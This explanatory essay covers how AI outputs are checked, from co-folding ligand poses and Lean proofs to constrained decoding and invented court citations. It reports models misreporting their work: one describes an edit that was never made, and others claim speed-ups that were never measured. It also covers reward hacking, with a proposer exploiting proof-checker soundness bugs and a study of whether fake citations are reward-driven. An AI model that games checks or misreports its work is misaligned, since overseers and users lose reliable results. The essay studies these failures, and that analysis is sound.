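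Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, analysed seven models that had each generated 25 poses per complex. Picking the pose with the highest ipTM gave a correct one 60.4% of the time, against 58.6% for picking at random. The gap was small partly because in about three-quarters of cases the 25 poses were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. Even in the remaining cases, picking by ipTM raised the success rate only from 54.3% to 61.4%.

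Agreement among the 25 poses was a better guide. Broster and colleagues took the distance from each pose to its three nearest neighbours, capped it at 2 Å and calculated

score = 1 − (average capped distance / 2 Å)

If every pose has three others within 0.2 Å, the score is at least 0.9. If no pose has another within 2 Å, it is zero. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for ipTM. The difference was largest at the bottom of the range. Of the predictions in the lowest tenth by agreement, 5.8% were correct, but in the lowest tenth by ipTM, 27.3% were. (For this comparison, a correct pose also had to be valid.)

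The method resembles asking a chatbot the same question twice and distrusting answers that differ. Both approaches miss errors that the model makes every time.

### Pockets altered so that the ligand no longer fits

Masters and colleagues tested whether co-folding models place a ligand because of the forces that hold it there. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids in contact with it in three ways:

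1. They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ligand.
2. They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and fills the pocket.
3. They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all kept ATP in essentially the same pose after the first change. After the second, two still put it entirely inside the filled pocket and the other two kept it close to its original position. After the third, all four still placed it in the original pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms.

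CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the researchers repeated the test on the complex of the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, which was not in it. Three of the models predicted nearly the same pose throughout, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even with the unaltered protein.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand within 2 Å of the experimental pose for 78% of the unaltered proteins. For the altered proteins, it still placed the ligand there 42% to 52% of the time, depending on the change. The share of unchanged poses was similar at other confidence levels, so a user could not have relied on the score as a warning.

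The expectation that the ligand should leave is itself a prediction, which Masters and colleagues checked with physical simulations. ATP spent 61% of the time bound to the normal CDK2 pocket, 42% after the change to glycine, and none after either of the other changes. The models' answer to the glycine test was therefore defensible, since the protein's backbone still offers some contacts and nothing blocks the pocket. The other two tests are much stronger evidence against the models.

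In a second experiment, the researchers attached methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, making it larger and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which the researchers counted as the expected response. But in the simulation, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after the first group and left only after the second. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 left it near the original site even when methyl groups filled every position.

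One explanation is that many co-folding models search databases for proteins with similar sequences and use the resulting alignment as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids in a chain of several hundred hardly affects that search, so the network receives almost the same alignment as before.

Co-folding models cannot report that a ligand does not bind. They have to place it somewhere, and the original pocket may be as good a guess as any other spot on the surface. Proteins with 11 simultaneous changes are also far from anything in the training data. Such guesses should come with low confidence, but they often did not. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* found a similar insensitivity among natural proteins. The model's scores often failed to separate a ligand's real target from related proteins with a similar pocket, so the paper describes them as unsuitable for predicting which of those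 proteins a drug will bind.

### Steering towards valid structures

Developers can correct many invalid structures while the model is still generating them. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Boltz-1 did this in a version called Boltz-1x. At each denoising step, the program penalises seven kinds of violation, including wrong handedness, clashes and double bonds that are not flat. It works on several candidates at once, favours those with the lowest penalties and shifts their atoms to reduce the penalties further.

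Such steering makes violations rarer but can't exclude them, because the penalties only push the atoms in the right direction, and the program may finish before they get there. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the push with a projection, which finds the nearest arrangement of atoms that satisfies all the constraints:

minimise ½‖x − x̂‖² subject to C(x) = 0

Here x̂ is the network's proposed positions, x is the corrected positions, and C(x) measures the violations. One complex with 7,082 atoms has about 13 million constraints, so the program enforces them one at a time and cycles through the list repeatedly.

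In one example, applying the projection to a network that had not trained with it, using only two denoising steps, produced a valid structure that was clearly wrong because it lacked a helix the protein should have had. After further training with the projection, the network recovered the helix, and its two-step predictions were about as accurate as those of standard models that take 200 steps.

Škrinjar and colleagues found that Boltz-1x fixed most of Boltz-1's validity failures but placed no more ligands correctly. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) reports how often current models' poses for 196 recent complexes from Runs N' Poses were valid, and how often they were also within 2 Å of the true pose. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

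| Model | Valid | Valid and correct | Valid but wrong | Correct, as a share of valid poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl (2026 development version) | 96.7% | 67.8% | 28.9% | 70% |
| Boltz-1x | 93.7% | 62.2% | 31.5% | 66% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 66.3% | 53.5% | 12.8% | 81% |
| Boltz-2 | 67.9% | 50.1% | 17.8% | 74% |
| Chai-1 | 71.2% | 49.5% | 21.7% | 70% |

Nearly a third of Boltz-1x's predictions obeyed the rules and were still wrong. A pose from AlphaFold 3 that passed the checks was more likely to be correct than one from Boltz-1x, although Boltz-1x had more correct and valid poses overall. When almost every pose passes a check, passing is hardly evidence that a particular pose is right. (The ranking of the models is less certain. Some of the researchers work for Pearl's developer, and Pearl and Boltz-2 trained on more recent structures than the others.)

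Accuracy can improve while validity falls. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes a method that uses measurements of how strongly ligands bind to steer a model derived from Boltz-1. The method improved accuracy but lowered validity by 6.5 points.

A failed check doesn't always mean a bad pose either. Scarpellini and colleagues point out that PoseBusters can flag a normal bond between a ligand and a metal ion as a clash, because it uses the radii of neutral atoms.

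Checks on bond lengths and clashes cannot detect a ligand in the wrong pocket. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes an example that, unlike the altered CDK2 pockets, involves a real drug and its target. The drug, zovegalisib, binds a mutant form of the protein PI3Kα in a hidden pocket near the one where ATP binds. Every model tested put it in the ATP pocket instead, about 16 Å from its true position, though the models generally predicted the protein's overall shape well.

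### Unfamiliar proteins and ligands

All four models that Škrinjar and colleagues tested became less accurate as the complexes became less similar to the training data. But the share of correctly placed ligands that were valid hardly changed, at about 67% in the lower half of the similarity scale and 72% in the upper half. A chemist therefore can't tell from a pose's validity whether the complex is unlike the training data.

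When the researchers gave a classical docking program the true protein structure and pocket, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. On the familiar complexes, copying the pose from the most similar training example came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The models usually found the right pocket even for less familiar complexes, so the main difficulty seems to be placing a new ligand within it.

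For the viral proteins in one competition, copying known poses was enough to place most ligands correctly. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several co-folding entries placed more than 80% of ligands correctly. A later baseline that only fitted each ligand to the known poses of similar ones reached about 70%.

Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of published structures than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. The extra data mainly made more of the test complexes familiar.

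The information a model receives can matter more. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Boltz-2 with and without an alignment of related protein sequences. On proteins from families the model had seen, its success rate was 66% either way. On new families, it was 2% without the alignment and 46% with it. The alignment therefore helps with many new proteins, though it may also keep a model from responding to a ruined pocket.

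Physics-based programs can still do better on unfamiliar complexes. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* tested predictions of how peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, bind to proteins, using complexes chosen to differ from the training data. The co-folding models did substantially worse on these complexes than on an older benchmark. HADDOCK, a physics-based docking program, produced a high-quality pose on its first attempt for 73.7% of the complexes, though it had the advantage of starting with the protein in its bound shape.

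*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* provides the best evidence in the models' favour. It compared predictions with 489 experimental structures of a single protein, Mac1, and found that the models could accurately reproduce poses of ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its experimental position in 92% of cases, Boltz-2 in 91% and Chai-1 in 90%, compared with 80% for a classical docking program. Placing the centre is easier than predicting the whole pose correctly. Because every complex involved the same protein, the result supports trusting the models on new ligands more than on new proteins.

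## Proofs and programs checked by machine

A ligand can pass every check on bond lengths and clashes and still sit in the wrong pocket, because those checks cover only part of what makes a pose correct. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, the theorem is true. A program can test each step, so a model can guess at a proof any number of times while the program rejects the invalid attempts.

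### What a proof checker does

Lean, a programming language that appeared in 2013, lets mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Software that checks proofs written this way is called a proof assistant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that such software spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking the same work by hand.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even can begin with m = 2a and n = 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, because a number is even if it is twice some whole number. The proof then has to name a whole number and show that twice this number is m + n. If a model names a × b, the proof needs 2a + 2b to equal 2ab, which doesn't follow, so Lean rejects it even if the model adds a persuasive explanation alongside the code. If the model names a + b, the step becomes 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which follows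 from a rule already in Lean's library, so Lean accepts it.

A part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check of a proof. It treats a theorem as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and the proof as an object of that type. It then checks mechanically that the object has the right type.

The hard part is formalization, which means translating mathematics into this form. Human proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, while Lean needs every step and can use only what people have already formalized. Models now do much of this translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from Axiom Math that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step.

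### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The published proof is 129 pages long.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and the mathematics was not new. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

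Without a checker, nobody could trust a chain of that length. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,500 were right would be about 5%. Lean checks each proof, so a faulty one can be found and redone instead of going unnoticed in the results that depend on it.

A checker doesn't determine what the agents should prove next, though. In early attempts they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, much as chess models lose track of the board in a long game. They succeeded after the researchers moved the work to a platform that records all the theorem statements and how they depend on one another.

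### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map scales small volumes near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, points close together land in different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points land in the same place, however far apart.

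In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule, found with Claude Fable 5. It turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A pocket calculator is enough to confirm the shared output. For the second point, the third formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is routine.

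Finding the map was far harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. The map's polynomials have degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (The post gives the first figure as 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329.) In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in Isabelle, a proof assistant independent of Lean, and extended it to every dimension above three. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

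A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that the question was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample. Its training had presumably ended before the news. Readers don't have to trust Fable to accept the counterexample, but Claude gave no evidence they could check for its claim that none had been found.

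Formalization can also expose errors in ordinary mathematical writing. Scientific American reports that a system from Math, Inc. turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and that such systems can find and correct minor errors in papers. In an account reposted by skybrian, a mathematician had Fable and ChatGPT write an exposition of some theory for use in Lean, and the team formalizing it found an explicit counterexample to one of its claims.

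This work has quickly grown in scale. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents have formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages, in about 16 million lines of Lean.

### The arithmetic of propose and check

Suppose each proposal is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n proposals is right is

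1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one proposal in 100 is right, 100 tries will produce at least one right proposal 63% of the time, and 300 tries will do so 95% of the time. An exact checker identifies the right proposal and rejects the wrong ones. With enough tries, the combined system nearly always succeeds and never gives a wrong answer, even though the model is wrong 99 times in 100.

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real proposals are not independent. Suppose it can't solve half of the problems at all and gets the other half right on 2% of tries. It still averages one correct answer in 100 tries, but 300 tries per problem solve only about half of the problems, and further tries add almost nothing. An exact checker still rejects the wrong answers.

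A checker that lets some errors through is much less useful. Suppose one proposal in 100 is right, and the checker passes every right one along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 50% of the proposals it accepts are right. The table gives this share for other cases.

| Proposals that are right | No wrong ones pass | 0.1% of wrong ones pass | 1% pass | 10% pass |
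|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be almost worthless for hard ones, where correct proposals are rare. Generating more proposals doesn't help, because more wrong ones pass the check along with more correct ones.

### When the checker is wrong

Lean's kernel has itself had errors. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe a bug, discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Comparator, the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs, was not vulnerable to it.

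The next bug was more serious because, according to Lean's notes for 28 July, an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you keep halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written to catch such failures, accepted it too, because the proof also exploited an unrelated bug there. According to excerpts skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

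An honest mistake in a proof would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, because the faulty definition had to go straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches it. The danger comes from a proposer that searches for whatever the checker accepts, and reinforcement learning on a checker's verdicts encourages that search. The 1% in the arithmetic above applies if wrong proposals are random, but a strong model searching for loopholes can do much better than chance.

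For now, reviewers can catch false proofs that a checker accepts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the trick. The post records a disagreement over whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. A false proof is also less likely to pass two independently written checkers, since it needs a flaw in each, but this only helps if both are up to date.

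### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem writes that for every n greater than 2, *there are* positive whole numbers a, b and c for which aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks much like the theorem, but setting all three numbers to 1 proves it, since 1 + 1 is not 1. Lean would correctly accept that proof, even though Fermat's theorem requires the inequality to hold for all positive whole numbers a, b and c.

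Anthropic guarded against this by having a program confirm that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. It also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so no agent had assumed a difficult step without proving it. Readers can then ignore most of the 13 million lines, but they still have to read or trust the statement and the definitions it uses.

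A new theorem may have no reference statement to compare it with. Ramos and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by proving that the entries in their formal Jacobian are the map's partial derivatives, as in the usual definition. When a system translates a problem and then proves its own translation, as Axiom's does, people still have to check the translation. That is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands the mathematics.

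### Forbidding invalid tokens

A program can also enforce a rule while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, it intervenes at every token.

1. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
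5. It samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rules forbid the first, a filter can remove it and rescale the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. If the filter works correctly and the output finishes, the output is certain to obey the rules. But filtering can change which valid output the model chooses.

Suppose a chess model writes a move as a piece followed by a square. White's only bishop is on f1. A white pawn on d3 blocks its path to c4, and its only legal move is to e2. The model gives B (bishop) a probability of 0.6 and N (knight) 0.4. After B, it gives 0.98 to c4 and 0.02 to e2. After N, it gives 0.9 to f3, the only legal knight move in this position, and 0.1 to illegal squares.

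| Move | Model's own probability | After discarding illegal moves | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bc4 (illegal) | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| Be2 | 0.012 | 3% | 60% |
| Nf3 | 0.360 | 97% | 40% |
| Illegal knight moves | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

If a program lets the model write whole moves and throws out the illegal ones, it ends up with Nf3 97% of the time. Constrained decoding, which removes illegal options at each step as the move is written, picks Be2 60% of the time, even though the model gave that move a very low probability. The program allowed B at the first step because a legal bishop move existed. By the time it ruled out c4, it could no longer go back and choose the knight.

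Park and colleagues (2024) analysed this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Their method records how much probability led to invalid outputs and makes the same paths less likely in later samples. In the chess example, it would learn that only 2% of the probability after B leads to a legal move and reduce the weight of B from 0.6 to 0.012. In tests on code and structured language tasks, its outputs were often more probable under the model than those from ordinary constrained decoding, but it needs repeated samples to learn these adjustments. Discarding whole invalid outputs and trying again also preserves the model's relative probabilities of valid outputs. This takes fewer than three tries on average in the chess example, but becomes impractical if only one output in a million is valid.

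Constraints can cover more than grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) enforced the type rules of the programming language TypeScript, which forbid, for example, passing text to a function that expects a number. This cut compilation errors by more than half and increased the share of programs that worked correctly. Fewer compilation errors don't guarantee more correct programs, because a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing.

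A constraint can also make answers worse if it leaves no room for intermediate steps. In *CRANE*, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) let models reason freely and applied the constraint only to the parts of the output that had to follow a formal grammar. This raised accuracy on symbolic reasoning problems by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

### Faster code that may not be faster

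Programmers usually check code by running tests, which compare its output with the expected output. These tests cannot confirm that the code has become faster. *Efficiency Hallucination* (Wilson, Kaiser and Musau, 2026) tested nine models on five short programs that the researchers considered already optimal, and on slower versions of the same programs. When asked only for faster code, the models edited every optimal program. When told to edit only if more than 90% confident of a speed-up, and otherwise to reply that the code was already optimal, they left the optimal programs unchanged in 20 of 45 cases. They still edited every slow version.

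In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash's output described removing an inefficient step that copied part of a list, but the original program had no such step.

The study is weaker evidence of false speed-ups than its title suggests, because the researchers never timed the code. They counted any change to a supposedly optimal program as an error, though some changes may have made it slightly faster. The first prompt also gave the models no option to decline, and each model saw only five optimal programs. The researchers also claim that a 10% error rate in judging edits guarantees at least 200 unsupported speed claims per 1,000 edits. That claim leaves out the correction terms in Kalai and colleagues' inequality and applies the inequality to a setting where nobody has shown that its conditions hold. The Gemini example is still a clear case of a false explanation that no ordinary test would catch, but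 that measuring the running time would.

### Data that fit the law too well

An output can obey a rule more exactly than real measurements would. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance. If someone measures the voltage and current of a 10-ohm resistor with separate instruments, each with random errors of about 1%, the voltage divided by the current will vary by about 1.4% around 10 ohms. If a table of supposedly separate measurements matches Ohm's law to 16 digits, someone calculated at least one of the columns. A checker that tested only Ohm's law would rate this invented table above the real one.

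*The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) reports this pattern in data GPT-5.2 generated when asked to simulate a short circuit containing diodes. The typical departure from Ohm's law was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data and 0.006 ohms in a real experiment. The paper concludes that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments beyond the models' training, and that larger models would not change this.

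The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The model had written a program that calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current, so the columns had to agree to within the computer's rounding error. A person who wrote the program the same way would have got the same result. The study covers one circuit and one model, which the paper dates to March 2024, well over a year before the first GPT-5 came out. The paper bases its claim about larger models on definitions that treat language models as unable to go beyond their training data, not on tests of larger models.

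Checking outputs one at a time also can't reveal whether they occur in the right proportions. If a simulated die never rolls a 6, each of its rolls is still valid. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) describes a similar failure in which a network generates only some of the kinds of output in its training data. Physicists who replace slow simulations with generative networks therefore have to compare whole collections of outputs. Their conventional simulations supply a reference, which gives them an advantage over people who study chatbots.

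### Whether constraints have to be built in

In *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, Banad and Sharif (2026) argue that checking outputs afterwards is the wrong approach for models that design chip layouts. Such a model can produce a layout that looks normal but contains features too small to print. They argue that larger models or more data cannot solve this problem, because training rewards resemblance to past layouts rather than printability. In their view, filtering doesn't solve it either, because the model stays the same and its next layout is just as likely to fail. They want developers to build the physics into the generator, either by having a simulator guide each step or by representing layouts in a form that can only describe printable ones.

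The paper is a perspective piece with no new experiments, and its strongest claim doesn't hold for generative models in general. GPT-6 Astra attempts far fewer illegal chess moves than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the best models of 2026 can multiply much longer numbers than GPT-4 could, although none of these models has built-in rules of chess or arithmetic. Filtering can also change the model itself if developers train it on the checker's verdicts. Liu and colleagues trained a small model this way, and its chess moves were legal more often.

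Banad and Sharif's case is stronger for chip design itself, where examples are scarce, manufacturing conditions change, and better average performance doesn't guarantee anything about the next layout. Kang and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that more data did not reliably correct a video model's motion outside its training range.

The time each check takes also matters. If one layout in 50 is valid and a simulation takes an hour, finding a valid layout takes 50 hours on average. If a better model or a built-in constraint raises the share to one in two, it takes two hours. When a check takes a fraction of a second, as with chess moves, the same improvement hardly matters. Banad and Sharif cite a method for designing light-based devices that used a simulator to guide each denoising step and needed about a third as many simulations as leading conventional optimizers.

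Developers can build in a rule only if they can enforce it before the output is complete. They can easily restrict a chess model to legal moves, but they can't restrict it to winning moves in every position without first working out which moves win. Similarly, a program can restrict a proof to logically valid steps, but the model may never reach the theorem. Banad and Sharif would still require independent simulation and testing before production, even for designs from a generator with built-in constraints.

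## Invented court citations and people's reliance on confident answers

Checking that a court decision exists takes far less work than simulating a chip layout. Anyone can look up the citation in a legal database, and some are free. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite decisions no court ever made.

The best-known example began on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers replied with a filing that cited several helpful decisions. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. They included:

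Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The citation has the right form, with the parties' names, the volume, series and page of the Federal Reporter, which publishes US appeals court decisions, and the court and year. But Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), found that the volume and page belong to a different court's decision and the docket number belongs to another case. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. The Varghese text named three real judges, one of them from the wrong appeals court. It began as a claim over one man's death and changed into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

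Schwartz knew about the free databases. He testified that he had looked for the full Varghese decision and couldn't find it, but relied on it anyway because he didn't believe ChatGPT could invent a case. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Phony ChatGPT Brief Leads to $5,000 Fine for NY Lawyers* (2023).

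### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 for the end of 2025, about a third as many. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

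These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI for a filing without trouble or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some of the growth may also come from courts paying closer attention.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the harshest outcomes. In a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had used AI to review the brief three times but never checked the citations personally, and cited more invented cases in two later filings. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a trial. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the fees and costs of the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations.

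Other courts have been lenient. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) discusses a case in which a lawyer cited one invented decision, and the judge found a violation but imposed no penalty.

### Why a model invents a citation

Legal citations are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed template, Charlotin told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But the details that fill the template are hard to infer. For example, the page on which a little-known decision begins is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess or decline to answer.

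Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model can end up guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model declines factual questions by default, including those about unfamiliar names. When it recognises a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and the model answers.

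The researchers tested this by changing the model's internal activity. The model normally declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, played. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, it replied that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Recognising a name and recalling facts about it are separate processes, and here only the first succeeded.

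This may help explain the Varghese citation. A question about an international airline, a well-known treaty and US bankruptcy law contains many familiar names, but their familiarity doesn't show that a relevant decision exists. The experiment covered one Anthropic model and mostly the names of people, so it is only indirect evidence about the ChatGPT of 2023.

### Inability or incentive

The recognition mechanism explains how a model fails to decline, but not why training leaves it so ready to answer. The model may lack the right citation. Or training may encourage answers that look well sourced, just as ordinary test scoring favours a guess over "I don't know". That would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to stand for.

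In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two explanations and registered the predictions before collecting the answers. The study used 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real works that few people had cited, and a third about works that did not exist.

A model can rarely produce a correct citation for either of the last two groups. If models invented citations only because they couldn't produce correct ones, they should do so about equally often for both. Naboulsi predicted that if incentives mattered, invented citations would increase most steeply during later training for the obscure but real works.

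Twelve open models from three families answered the questions. Each family had a base model and three later stages of training. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. But the share rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the main prediction failed, and it failed again after Naboulsi added three more models.

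Base models rarely cite anything, which explains part of the rise. One gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of the first training stage after the base model, in which a model imitates example answers. That stage doesn't use rewards, so rewards are unlikely to be the main cause.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Among models with further training, about 34% of answers to a plain question contained an invented citation. Asking for a longer answer raised this to 45%, and asking for at least two citations raised it to 74%. When asked for citations, the three original base models invented fewer, but a fourth, added later, invented more.

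An answer counted as fabricated if it contained even one invented citation, so asking for more citations gave the models more chances to invent one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect became much smaller but did not disappear. Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation had a large opposite effect. Across all twelve models, 32% of answers then included a citation, compared with 68% for the plain question.

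Naboulsi also trained a simple judge on features such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The judge scored a fully trained model's answers higher than its base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. A reward based on such a judge would therefore favour more citations, real or invented, but the study doesn't show that any developer used one.

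Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have been following an instruction to provide citations. Settling this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The percentages are also uncertain, because another language model classified the citations as real or invented. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, about 22% of the citations that model classified as invented were real, and it missed about 22% of the invented ones. The study included none of the leading commercial models.

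### How people read confident answers

An invented citation does harm only if someone relies on it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers.

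Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the longer answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, so that uncertain answers began with a statement of doubt, readers' estimates improved in both respects. The model's confidence was thus a useful guide to its reliability, but its usual wording did not convey that confidence.

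Expressions of doubt affect what people do as well as what they believe. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

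In a later experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources can help because readers can look them up, but readers who only notice that an answer has sources may trust it more without good reason.

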